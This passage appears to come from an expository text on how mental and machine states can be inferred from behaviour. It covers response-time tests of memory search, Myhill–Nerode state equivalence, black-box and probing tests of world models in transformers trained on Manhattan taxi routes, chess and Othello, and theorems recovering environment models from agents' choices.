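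According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg concluded in a 2016 review of fifty years of evidence that serial exhaustive search was still the best explanation. He may well be right, but Townsend's result means that the straight line alone isn't enough to show it.

### Slowing each process separately

Psychologists can learn more from response times if they vary the processes as well as the number of items. Sternberg published an early version of this method in 1969, and Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended it to parallel processes in 1995.

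Suppose a task involves two processes, A and B, such as detecting a dot on the left of a screen and detecting one on the right. The experimenter slows A by dimming the left dot and slows B by dimming the right one. This gives four conditions. L stands for a slowed process and H for one at normal speed, with A's letter first, so LH means that only A is slow. The experimenter measures the average time in each condition and calculates

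(LL − LH) − (HL − HH).

The first bracket is the delay from slowing B when A is slow, and the second is the delay from slowing B when A is fast. The result shows whether the effects of slowing A and slowing B interact.

Let each process take 100 ms normally and 160 ms when slowed.

| How the processes combine | LL | LH | HL | HH | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both needed | 320 | 260 | 260 | 200 | 0 |
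| Parallel, waits for both | 160 | 160 | 160 | 100 | −60 |
| Parallel, stops at the first | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +60 |

Suppose two processes, A and B, each take 100 ms, or 160 ms when slowed. In a serial system, slowing B adds 60 ms whether or not A is slowed. In a parallel system that waits for both, slowing B makes no difference if A is already slow, because the response has to wait 160 ms for A anyway. In a parallel system that responds as soon as either finishes, slowing B matters only if A is slow too, because otherwise A triggers the response after 100 ms.

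Real processes vary from trial to trial, but the signs still hold under suitable assumptions. For the parallel system that stops at the first finish, the average time depends on the chance that both processes are still running at each moment. If A and B are independent, the result is

∫ [P_L(A > t) − P_H(A > t)] [P_L(B > t) − P_H(B > t)] dt,

where P_L(A > t) is the chance that A is still running at time t when slowed, and P_H(A > t) is the same chance at normal speed. If slowing a process makes it at least as likely to be still running at every moment, neither bracket is ever negative, so the result is positive as long as the two slowdowns overlap in time. The result for a system that waits for both is the same number with a minus sign, because the earlier and later finishing times always add up to A + B, which gives zero.

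The formula gives zero for the average response times of a serial system whether the system needs both processes or stops after one. If it picks one process at random and stops when that one finishes, the four averages are 160, 130, 130 and 100 ms, which give zero. The experimenter can distinguish the two systems from their full distributions of response times, by applying the same formula to the proportion of trials still unanswered at each moment. The result is zero throughout for the system that stops after one process. If the system needs both, the result is negative between 200 and 260 ms and positive between 260 and 320 ms, and these cancel out in the average.

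The test assumes that the other stages, such as pressing the button, take the same time on average in all four conditions. Above all, it assumes that each change slows only the process it targets. For example, dimming the left dot must not affect how long the person takes to detect the right one.

Townsend's parallel search violates this assumption. Suppose A and B share a fixed capacity, and the response comes only after both finish. With the whole capacity, each would take 100 ms when fast and 160 ms when slow. When both are fast, each runs at half speed and they finish together at 200 ms. When only B is slow, A finishes at 200 ms, and B then uses the whole capacity to finish at 260 ms. When both are slow, they finish at 320 ms. These times match the serial system's, so the result is zero.

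Slowing A delayed B from 260 to 320 ms, even though the experimenter didn't manipulate B directly. The factorial test can therefore distinguish serial processing from independent parallel processes, but the parallel search that reproduced Sternberg's results also looks serial on this test. To rule out that kind of search, an experimenter needs some other reason to believe that the processes don't share capacity, or a brain recording that shows whether both are active at once.

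## Street maps and chess boards in sequence models

Psychologists who study memory search have to guess which states the mind passes through, but in chess and street navigation, anyone with the rules or the map can work out exactly which position a sequence of moves leads to. Researchers can train a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, only on lists of moves. They can then check whether its predictions fit the board or the map, and ask what the result implies about its internal states.

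### Machines observed from outside

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. It starts in a fixed state, reads one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state that depends only on its current state and the symbol. An example from the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics 1 Computation and Logic* reads a binary number and tracks its remainder after division by 3. Writing a 0 at the end of a binary number doubles it, and writing a 1 doubles it and adds one, so the old remainder and the new digit determine the new remainder.

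| Remainder so far | After reading 0 | After reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the machine answers "yes" when the remainder is 0 and "no" otherwise, and an experimenter can see only the answers. The machine answers "no" after reading either 1 or 10 (two in binary). If it then reads another 1, the first input becomes 11 (three) and gets a "yes", while the second becomes 101 (five) and gets a "no". The machine must therefore have been in different states after reading 1 and after reading 10.

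No continuation separates 1 from 100 (four), because both have remainder 1. A machine could still end in different states after reading them. For example, a second machine with six states keeps the remainder after division by 6 and answers "yes" for 0 and 3. It gives the same answer as the first machine for every number, but it ends in state 1 after reading 1 and in state 4 after reading 100. Its state also shows whether the number is odd or even, which never affects the answer. The adding network likewise stored a difference it didn't use.

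Edward Moore analysed experiments of this kind in 1956. He proved that if a machine can get from any state to any other, the smallest machine that no experiment can distinguish from it is unique, apart from the names of its states. The three-state machine is the smallest equivalent of the six-state one. If a machine has n states and none is redundant, n − 1 inputs are enough to distinguish any two states.

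Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine unless the experimenter assumes a maximum number of states, because a larger machine could behave identically throughout the experiment and differently afterwards. And an experimenter with a single copy of a machine may be unable to find out which state it started in, because an input that distinguishes one pair of states can make another pair permanently indistinguishable. This second limit matters little for sequence models, since a tester can restart them from the same text as often as necessary.

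*Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) quotes Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, who simplified Moore's machines to a "black box" that answers only yes or no. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, applies to machines of this simpler kind. Let L be the set of sequences that get a "yes". Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is in L exactly when s₂x is in L.

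By the theorem, a finite automaton can give these answers exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. In a game, "yes" can mean that a sequence of moves is legal. Two histories then lead to the same state of this smallest automaton exactly when they allow the same legal continuations.

The complete behaviour of such a machine therefore determines its minimal states and the transitions between them, up to renaming. It doesn't determine whether the machine has redundant states or how it stores its states. For example, three chess programs could behave identically while one stores a grid of pieces, another stores a list of pieces, and the third stores only the moves so far and works out the position again every turn.

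Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, could realistically have that third design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer can use every earlier item whenever it makes a prediction. Training it to predict the next item therefore doesn't force it to summarise the history in any one internal state. It could behave exactly like the smallest automaton without holding that automaton's state in one place.

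### Why next-move accuracy misleads

The obvious way to test a sequence model is to check whether its next move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal history, it also gets every longer continuation right. But a model can come very close to this standard without any information about the state.

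Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, ignoring any four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room. Now take a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 whatever has happened so far. Its moves can be illegal only if some column is full. With columns 1,000 high, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so the share of positions with no full column is

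(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

The model is right in more than 99% of positions and has no information about any of them.

Only longer continuations can expose it, and most of those are uninformative too. For one pair of positions with the same legal next moves, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that are legal from both, even though a suitable sequence of four moves can tell the positions apart.

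### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues turned the two halves of the Myhill–Nerode theorem into tests. Because a real model gives every move some probability, they count it as allowing a continuation only if it gives each move in the continuation a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same true state. The tester samples 30 continuations from the model after the first history and checks whether the model also allows them after the second. The pair scores 1 if all 30 pass and 0 if any fails. The average score across pairs is the model's compression precision.

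The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. The tester looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history and illegal after the second. Distinction recall is the share of these that the model allows after the first history and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of all continuations the model treats this way that really are legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

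A model needs to do well on both tests. The Connect-4 model that treats all histories alike has perfect compression precision and a distinction recall of zero. A model that treated every history as a new state could have high distinction recall but low compression precision.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", but the training data did not include the map itself. One model learned from shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

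Given new pairs of origin and destination, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer could usually identify the current intersection. The models did much worse on the compression and distinction tests.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
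|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-path models have low distinction recall partly because they learned to find shortest paths. A legal detour is never part of a shortest path, so even a perfect shortest-path navigator would give it a low probability and score lower. Compression is a fairer test for these models, because the best route to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection.

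The compression test is strict, however, because a pair passes only if all 30 sampled continuations pass. If each continuation had an independent 97.7% chance of passing, only about half of the pairs would pass (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50), so the random-walk model's score doesn't mean that it got half of the continuations wrong. Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations sampled made little difference to the results, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain pairs. With continuations of a single move, the random-walk model scored 100%.

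Detours show that the failures have practical consequences. As a model produced a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its turn with a random legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
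| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the replacement was instead the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell to 0.51.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The random-walk model's map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To test whether the model had the right map but made occasional mistakes, they took correct routes, introduced random errors at the model's error rate, and drew the map again. This map looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map".

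The contrast was even clearer between two models that earlier researchers had trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on randomly generated ones. Both did well on next-move and probe tests, but black-box tests revealed a difference that the probes had missed. Compression precision was 0.00 for the championship model and 0.98 for the other. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's moves, only 5% of the championship model's games remained valid, against 97% for the other.

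The researchers also gave eight general language models, including GPT-4, puzzles about three people in three seats. Each model solved between 77% and 100% of the puzzles whose clues fixed everyone's seat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, the models often accepted different further clues after each set, and their compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models are now outdated, and their scores are not evidence of what current models can do.

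### Playing against chess models

The threshold in these tests is a weakness, because a move with a probability of 0.9% counts as forbidden and one with 1.1% as allowed. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by checking only whether the model's most probable move is legal. They trained 24 transformers on chess, using six collections of random, human and computer games and four training methods. An opponent then played White against each model, making only legal moves and trying to reach a position where the model would make an illegal one.

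None of the 24 models always played legally. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest collections of games chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. How often a model played illegally depended heavily on its opponent. The table shows the results for a model trained on ten million random games to predict the next move.

| How White chooses among its legal moves | Games in which the model makes an error |
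|---|---|
| The move that the model rates most likely | 17% |
| The move that the model rates least likely | 52% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97% |

The errors include wrongly predicting that the game has ended. Illegal moves account for 45 of the 97 percentage points in the last row, and these predictions account for the rest.

Models trained on large collections of good games at first looked more reliable. One trained on 16 million human games failed in fewer than 40% of games that started from openings in its training data, even against the strongest opponent. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves instead, the model failed in 67% of games that opened with 20 such moves and 86% of those that opened with 60. Good players reach only a small part of the positions that the rules allow, so the earlier games had mostly kept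 the model in positions similar to those in its training data.

An illegal move proves that the model's outputs don't always follow the rules, but it doesn't show why. The model might have no accurate internal representation of the board, or it might have one and not use it to choose the move.

### Decoding a state and using it

Balogh and Jelasity used a linear probe to look for the board, predicting the contents of all 64 squares from the model's last layer. In half of the models, they trained the probe and the model together, and for the largest collections these probes were almost perfect. The accurate boards had very little effect on the models' play. Training with a probe hardly reduced the number of errors, and an opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe was usually less successful than one that played at random.

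They also checked the illegal moves from those games against the decoded boards. In models trained on the three largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. So in most cases the probe had recovered enough of the position to rule out the move the model then made.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in the predictions of most of the models. Their evidence is good but indirect, because they didn't change the board inside a model and measure the effect on its moves. They found that the directions the probe used in the last layer were nearly at right angles to those used to predict the next move. But unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are usually almost at right angles. A model may also have finished using the board by the last layer, so an earlier layer could hold a version that does affect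 the moves.

A researcher can also credit a model with work that the probe did. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) trained decoders to track people and objects through short stories. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, a reader has to infer that the football is there too. Liu's decoder used a language model's activations after each sentence to identify where each person was and who held what, then applied a fixed rule that objects move with their holders. It located the objects correctly 98.1% of the time.

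Liu then ran the same decoder on the input embeddings of each sentence, the vectors that stand for its words before the model has processed them, and accuracy was 98.5%. The embeddings of one sentence contain nothing about the sentences before it, so the decoder itself must have kept track of the story. Its success is therefore no evidence about whether the language model did so too.

A simpler readout is less open to this objection. When Liu's decoder classified each sentence separately, without carrying information forward, its accuracy on the model's activations was only 46.2%, even with the fixed rule. The taxi and chess probes read a single internal state and had no memory of earlier moves, so they couldn't have reconstructed a route or a game themselves. They could still have found information that the model never used.

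### A map that the outputs don't always follow

Finding out whether a model uses a map requires an intervention. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) carried out several on the random-walk taxi model that Vafa and colleagues had tested.

For each intersection, they first looked for a direction in the model's activations by comparing the average activations when the taxi was there with the average when it was elsewhere. At the best layer, these directions identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations so that the encoded position became an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the edit changed the model's next move to the one that would reach the destination from the new position in at least one situation. One success per intersection is a lenient standard,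 but the edits would not have had this effect if the model did not use the encoded position.

The model also encodes how the streets connect. The researchers added an intersection's direction to the activations, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A separate set of activations encodes the compass bearing of the destination. With these removed, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

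So the model has a good map and uses it, although its routes had suggested a bad one. The errors arise when the model misidentifies its position on the map. Its activations represent thousands of intersections as directions, and these overlap because 90% of the variation among them lies in 244 of 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak and these dimensions are noisy, the direction for another intersection can become active, and the model may then make a move that would be legal at that intersection.

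Such slips are often harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a move that is legal from the mistaken position is often legal from the true one. The model can also use its record of recent positions to recover. Slips are more harmful late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. This situation makes up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the map-drawing test, in which 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues sorted most of these errors into four types. Removing the noise from the position signal reduced the probability that the model gave to illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type.

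This also explains why the control with random errors was misleading. It ruled out a good map with random errors, but not a good map with errors that depend on the length of the ride and on which intersections have similar directions. Only an examination of the activations revealed this possibility.

Beckmann and colleagues checked the compression test. In 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection, they could decode the correct intersection after both histories, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept the histories fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but they could still decode the correct intersection after both histories in 99.8% of cases. Most of the failures therefore came from difficulties during the rest of the ride, not from the model placing the taxi at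 different intersections after the two histories.

Different outputs require different internal states, so failing the compression test shows that the two histories leave the model in different states, where a state includes everything the model can attend to. These states can still represent the same location, because the Myhill–Nerode theorem only distinguishes whole states. The strength of the position signal and the noise around it can also depend on the history, and either can affect later moves.

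Vafa and colleagues were right that the outputs do not consistently follow the map of Manhattan, which is what matters to someone who wants directions. But their claim was too strong as a conclusion about the random-walk model's internal representations. That model scored far better than the other two, so its map is no reason to assume that the shortest-path models have equally good ones.

Changes in training can make an internal summary of the state more likely. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict the next item and also to predict its own next internal state from its present state and that item. They prove that, if both predictions are perfect, each internal state must contain everything from the history that helps to predict the future. Knowing that a model met this condition would rule out the design that recomputes the position every turn. *Toward Consistent World Models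 with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves ahead during training also improved compression precision on the taxi routes.

### Testers with limited resources

The Myhill–Nerode theorem assumes a tester who can try every continuation, however long. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, Nixon (2026) asks what remains of the theorem when the tester has limited memory and time. The tester is a controller with at most m memory states that interacts with an environment for T steps, choosing actions and receiving observations that may be noisy. Two histories are equivalent for a given set of controllers if, under each controller in the set, later observations have the same probabilities after either history.

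Nixon proves that each set of controllers has its own smallest version of the environment that preserves everything those controllers can observe. This version is unique up to renaming. A weaker set of controllers can only merge more histories. The structure that behaviour determines therefore depends on which controllers are used to test the environment.

One of Nixon's examples is a standard planning problem called Tiger, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. Over ten steps, there are 2,047 possible observation histories. Controllers that can follow any fixed schedule of actions sort these into 1,024 classes, while controllers that can only repeat a single action sort them into 56. In a small grid world over three steps, both kinds of controller produced the same 22 classes, so extra flexibility doesn't always distinguish more histories.

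The theorem doesn't give a fast way to find these classes. Nixon's exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the exact results cover only small problems. Experiments on larger problems use the weaker controllers or random sampling.

Consider Connect-4 on a board with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A tester who can check only single moves learns which columns are full, and so can sort the positions into at most 2⁷ = 128 classes. With continuations of up to k moves, the tester can also count the spaces left in any column that has fewer than k, which gives (k + 1)⁷ classes. Continuations of up to ten moves let the tester sort the roughly 10²¹ positions into about 19 million classes. The tester needs continuations of 1,000 moves to distinguish every position.

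## Recovering an agent's model of its environment from its choices

Researchers tested the taxi and chess models by checking their outputs against a known street map or the rules of chess. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and infer how an environment works from the choices of a skilled agent. An agent is any system that chooses actions to achieve goals, such as a robot or a game-playing program.

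In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can behave intelligently without an internal model of the world, because it can keep looking at the world itself. A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues in *General agents contain world models* (2025) seems to count against this. They prove that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of multi-step goals, one can calculate an accurate predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

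### What the theorem assumes

Let P_ss′(a) be the probability that taking action a in state s leads next to state s′. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent always sees the current state. Its policy π, the rule by which it chooses, gives exactly one action for each history and goal.

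A goal ψ is a list of steps to complete in order, where a step might be reaching a certain state eventually or on the next move. A goal can also consist of several lists, any one of which can be completed to achieve it. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest list.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For some failure rate δ between 0 and 1, and for every goal ψ of depth at most n, it has to satisfy

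P(τ ⊨ ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) max_π′ P(τ ⊨ ψ | π′, s₀).

The left side is the chance that the agent's trajectory τ, its sequence of states and actions from the starting state s₀, achieves the goal. The maximum on the right is the best chance any policy π′ could have of achieving it. This condition is called a regret bound because regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance.

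If n is greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂_ss′(a) of each transition probability, with

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimates become more accurate as the agent gets better or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 reveals the probabilities accurately if the goals are deep enough. For the same guarantee, n − 1 must be ten times as large as it is for a perfect agent.

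### Finding the switch

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability p = 0.7. A tester who doesn't know p asks the robot to turn either left or right and then push the door ten times. The robot achieves its goal if it turns left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than k times.

The robot can always return to the door and has no deadline, so turning left or right doesn't affect its later chances. A perfect agent turns left if "at most k" is more likely and right if "more than k" is, so the tester needs to see only this first move.

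| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

The robot switches at k = 7, which suggests a probability p near 7/10. Richens and colleagues' main algorithm subtracts half a try from k and divides by 10, which gives an estimate of 0.65, while the proof of their general error bound uses 7/10. A perfect agent would switch at 7 for any p between about 0.645 and 0.741, so ten tries can't narrow p down further.

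An imperfect agent can switch in the wrong place only if the two options are close in probability. With δ = 0.2, the robot still has to switch at 7, because choosing the less likely option at k = 6 or k = 7 would give it less than 80% of the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

The error bound comes from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of openings in m tries, and let k* be the smallest k at which the agent chooses "at most k". The regret bound implies that

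P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

For a perfect agent, both right-hand sides are 1/2, so k* is the median of X. For other agents, k* can't lie far out in either tail. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality says that the chance of X being at least t standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Together with the two conditions, this gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ), and therefore

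|k* − mp| ≤ √[mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)].

Dividing by m gives the error in k*/m. Each try takes two steps, reaching the door to push it and getting the required result, and the opening turn adds one more, so the depth is n = 2m + 1. Substituting for m gives the theorem's bound. For ten tries, p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the bound allows an error of up to 0.145. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take more than 2,100 tries.

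Rare outcomes are the hardest to recover in relative terms. With ten tries, a perfect agent makes the same choices whether an outcome's probability is 6% or zero, because the most likely number of occurrences is zero either way.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training.

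A simpler kind of question compares a run of successes with a run of failures. In the door example, the robot would prefer trying for three openings in a row (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) to trying for one failure (0.3), but would prefer trying for one failure to trying for four openings in a row (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). For a perfect agent, these two choices alone show that p, the probability that the door opens, is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

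All the agents violated the theorem's assumption, because each failed as badly as possible on some goals. But their average regret was much lower, and the extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. As training allowed the agents to handle deeper goals with an average regret of 0.04, the average error in these probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth.

Asking the same agent about deeper goals helped much less. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and then only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment, which further questions can't correct.

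Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that needs only low average regret and allows agents to choose at random. With m tries and average regret δ̄, one form of the bound on the average error is

1.73/√m + 1.5δ̄ + a term that shrinks as 1/m.

The middle term doesn't depend on m, so deeper questions can't remove it.

The experiment is a good test of the extraction procedure but a weak test of whether agents need models. The agents were model-based, meaning that each learned estimates of the transition probabilities and used them to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices, but the researchers already knew there was a model to recover. A stronger test would use agents trained without any explicit model.

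### Agents with fewer goals

An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need to know these probabilities, only which action is most likely to work. Suppose the robot has to get through the door on its next move, and can either push or pull. It will push if pushing works with probability 0.9 and pulling with 0.1, and it will also push if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5.

Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals does not constrain any single transition probability. Every action might have the same effects, so any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. The multi-step goals avoid this problem because they compare the outcomes of repeating one action, and changing k shows where the transition probability lies.

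Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) works out how much the optimal policy for a single reward reveals to someone who starts with no knowledge of the environment. The amount is the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or roughly a fortieth of a bit for each of the 2,000 transition probabilities.

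*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that can carry out a limited set of intended actions, such as picking up any block within reach. These agents must have a predictive model of the actions relevant to those intentions, but they need not model everything else that could happen. An agent's competence is therefore evidence that it models the parts of the world where being wrong would make it fail, but not that it models the rest.

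### What "contain" means

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error, and they prove that the agent's policy determines one. They say the proof doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it.

An agent can meet the proof's conditions without containing anything that looks like a model. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. For each transition, and for each k from 0 to 9, a table lists the best first move in the ten-try game, which takes 20,000 entries. A second table, with 400 entries, lists which action to take in each state to get to any other. The agent plays all these games as well as possible, but no part of it predicts the next state.

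Even so, its first table contains the transition probabilities. In the ten entries for the sticky door, the best move changes at k = 7. An engineer could replace those ten entries with the number 7, and the agent would make the same choices, but the result would look much more like a world model. Behaviour shows that the agent has the information, but not whether the agent stores it as probabilities or as a list of answers.

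A table is realistic only because the proof uses so few goals. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent of limited size that could achieve all of them would have to calculate its choices somehow. That makes a predictive component more plausible, but the argument depends on the agent's size, which the theorem doesn't use.

The theorem also gives little indication of where the agent stores the information. Richens and colleagues write that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. But to handle one ten-try game, the activations need only enough information to choose between left and right. The probability can be recovered from the agent's choices across many values of k, and the agent could keep most of that information in its weights. Beckmann and colleagues had stronger evidence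 for a map in the taxi model, because when they changed its encoded position, its next move changed accordingly.

The extraction procedure returns an estimate for any policy, but the estimate is trustworthy only if the agent is competent. To check the regret bound directly, a tester would need to know the best possible chance of success, which usually requires already knowing the environment. Richens and colleagues describe the alternative of assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers what the agent believes, whether or not it is true, but this takes for granted that the agent has a model.

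A poor result doesn't show that an agent lacks a model of its environment, because the agent can know how the environment works and still plan badly. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* similarly argues that, to claim a foundation model has no robust world model, researchers need either to examine its internals or to argue that their behavioural tests draw out everything it can do.

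Even exact transition probabilities don't determine everything about the environment. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. When pushing works, pulling might always have worked too, or it might never have worked. Nayebi's paper proves that the transition probabilities can't, in general, distinguish such cases, so the choices of an agent that is perfect at these goals can't either.

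### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the probabilities can still be recovered, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

A robot that can't tell where it is can wander at random, and with no deadline it will eventually push the door ten times. Its chance of success is then the same as that of a robot that can see, and its only real decision is whether to turn left or right at the start. The goals are defined by the true states, so the robot could succeed without being able to tell that it had.

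If the goals referred only to the robot's observations, and every state looked the same, the transition probabilities would not affect its best policy, so its choices could not reveal them. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

The same paper extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is less than 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" always has a 50% chance of picking the option that comes true. That is at least half the best possible chance, so a regret bound with δ = 1/2 would allow the agent to toss a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

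Nayebi uses goals about future observations. The agent sees a history of observations and bets on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Yes-or-no bets aren't enough to recover the event's probability, because a perfect agent bets "yes" whether the probability is 60% or 90%. The tester can instead let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% one, the event's probability is between 65% and 75%. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

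These bets recover the probabilities of future observations, not the hidden states that produce them.

### What the agent has to remember

Partial observation, however, allows a firmer conclusion about internal states. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both must choose its bets with the same probabilities. Its average chance of winning is then 0.5, while the best possible is 0.8, so its regret is 0.375 as a fraction of the best possible. If its average regret on this pair is lower, its memory must distinguish the histories. Nayebi proves a general version of this result.

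This is the rule that different outputs need different internal states, applied to an agent's performance. A tester doesn't have to see every bet, because a low enough average regret is sufficient.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose two buildings have identical junctions, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in the two buildings when it reaches the junction, or at least different probabilities of each memory. Its shortfall from the best possible performance has to be small compared with how much a wrong turn hurts performance and with the chance of reaching the junction, because otherwise it could guess and still do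 nearly as well as possible.

Yamin and colleagues need a further assumption to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's memory. They define extra goals whose values are averages over the possible next states, and assume that one can read those values from the memory. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because enough of these averages determine the next-state probabilities. Success at the original goals guarantees only that the memories differ.

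Nayebi also shows that two agents must have matching memories if both have almost no regret on the same tests and neither remembers any distinction that the tests don't require. An invertible map then connects their memories, so behaviour determines the memory up to the same kind of transformation that relates the two larger adding networks. But the tests can't confirm that an agent remembers no unnecessary distinctions, just as outputs can't reveal an adding network's idle unit.

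## Word probabilities and the vectors inside a language model

A tester has to infer an agent's probabilities from its choices, but a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and some providers show users part of the list. The last step of that calculation is simple enough that a tester can work backwards from the probabilities to the vectors that produced them, up to a linear map.

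The model's layers turn the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers, the context vector f(x). The model also stores a vector g(y) of the same length for each word y in its vocabulary, which includes pieces of words. It scores each word by the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores, which researchers call logits, into probabilities:

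p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary.

### Changes that leave every probability the same

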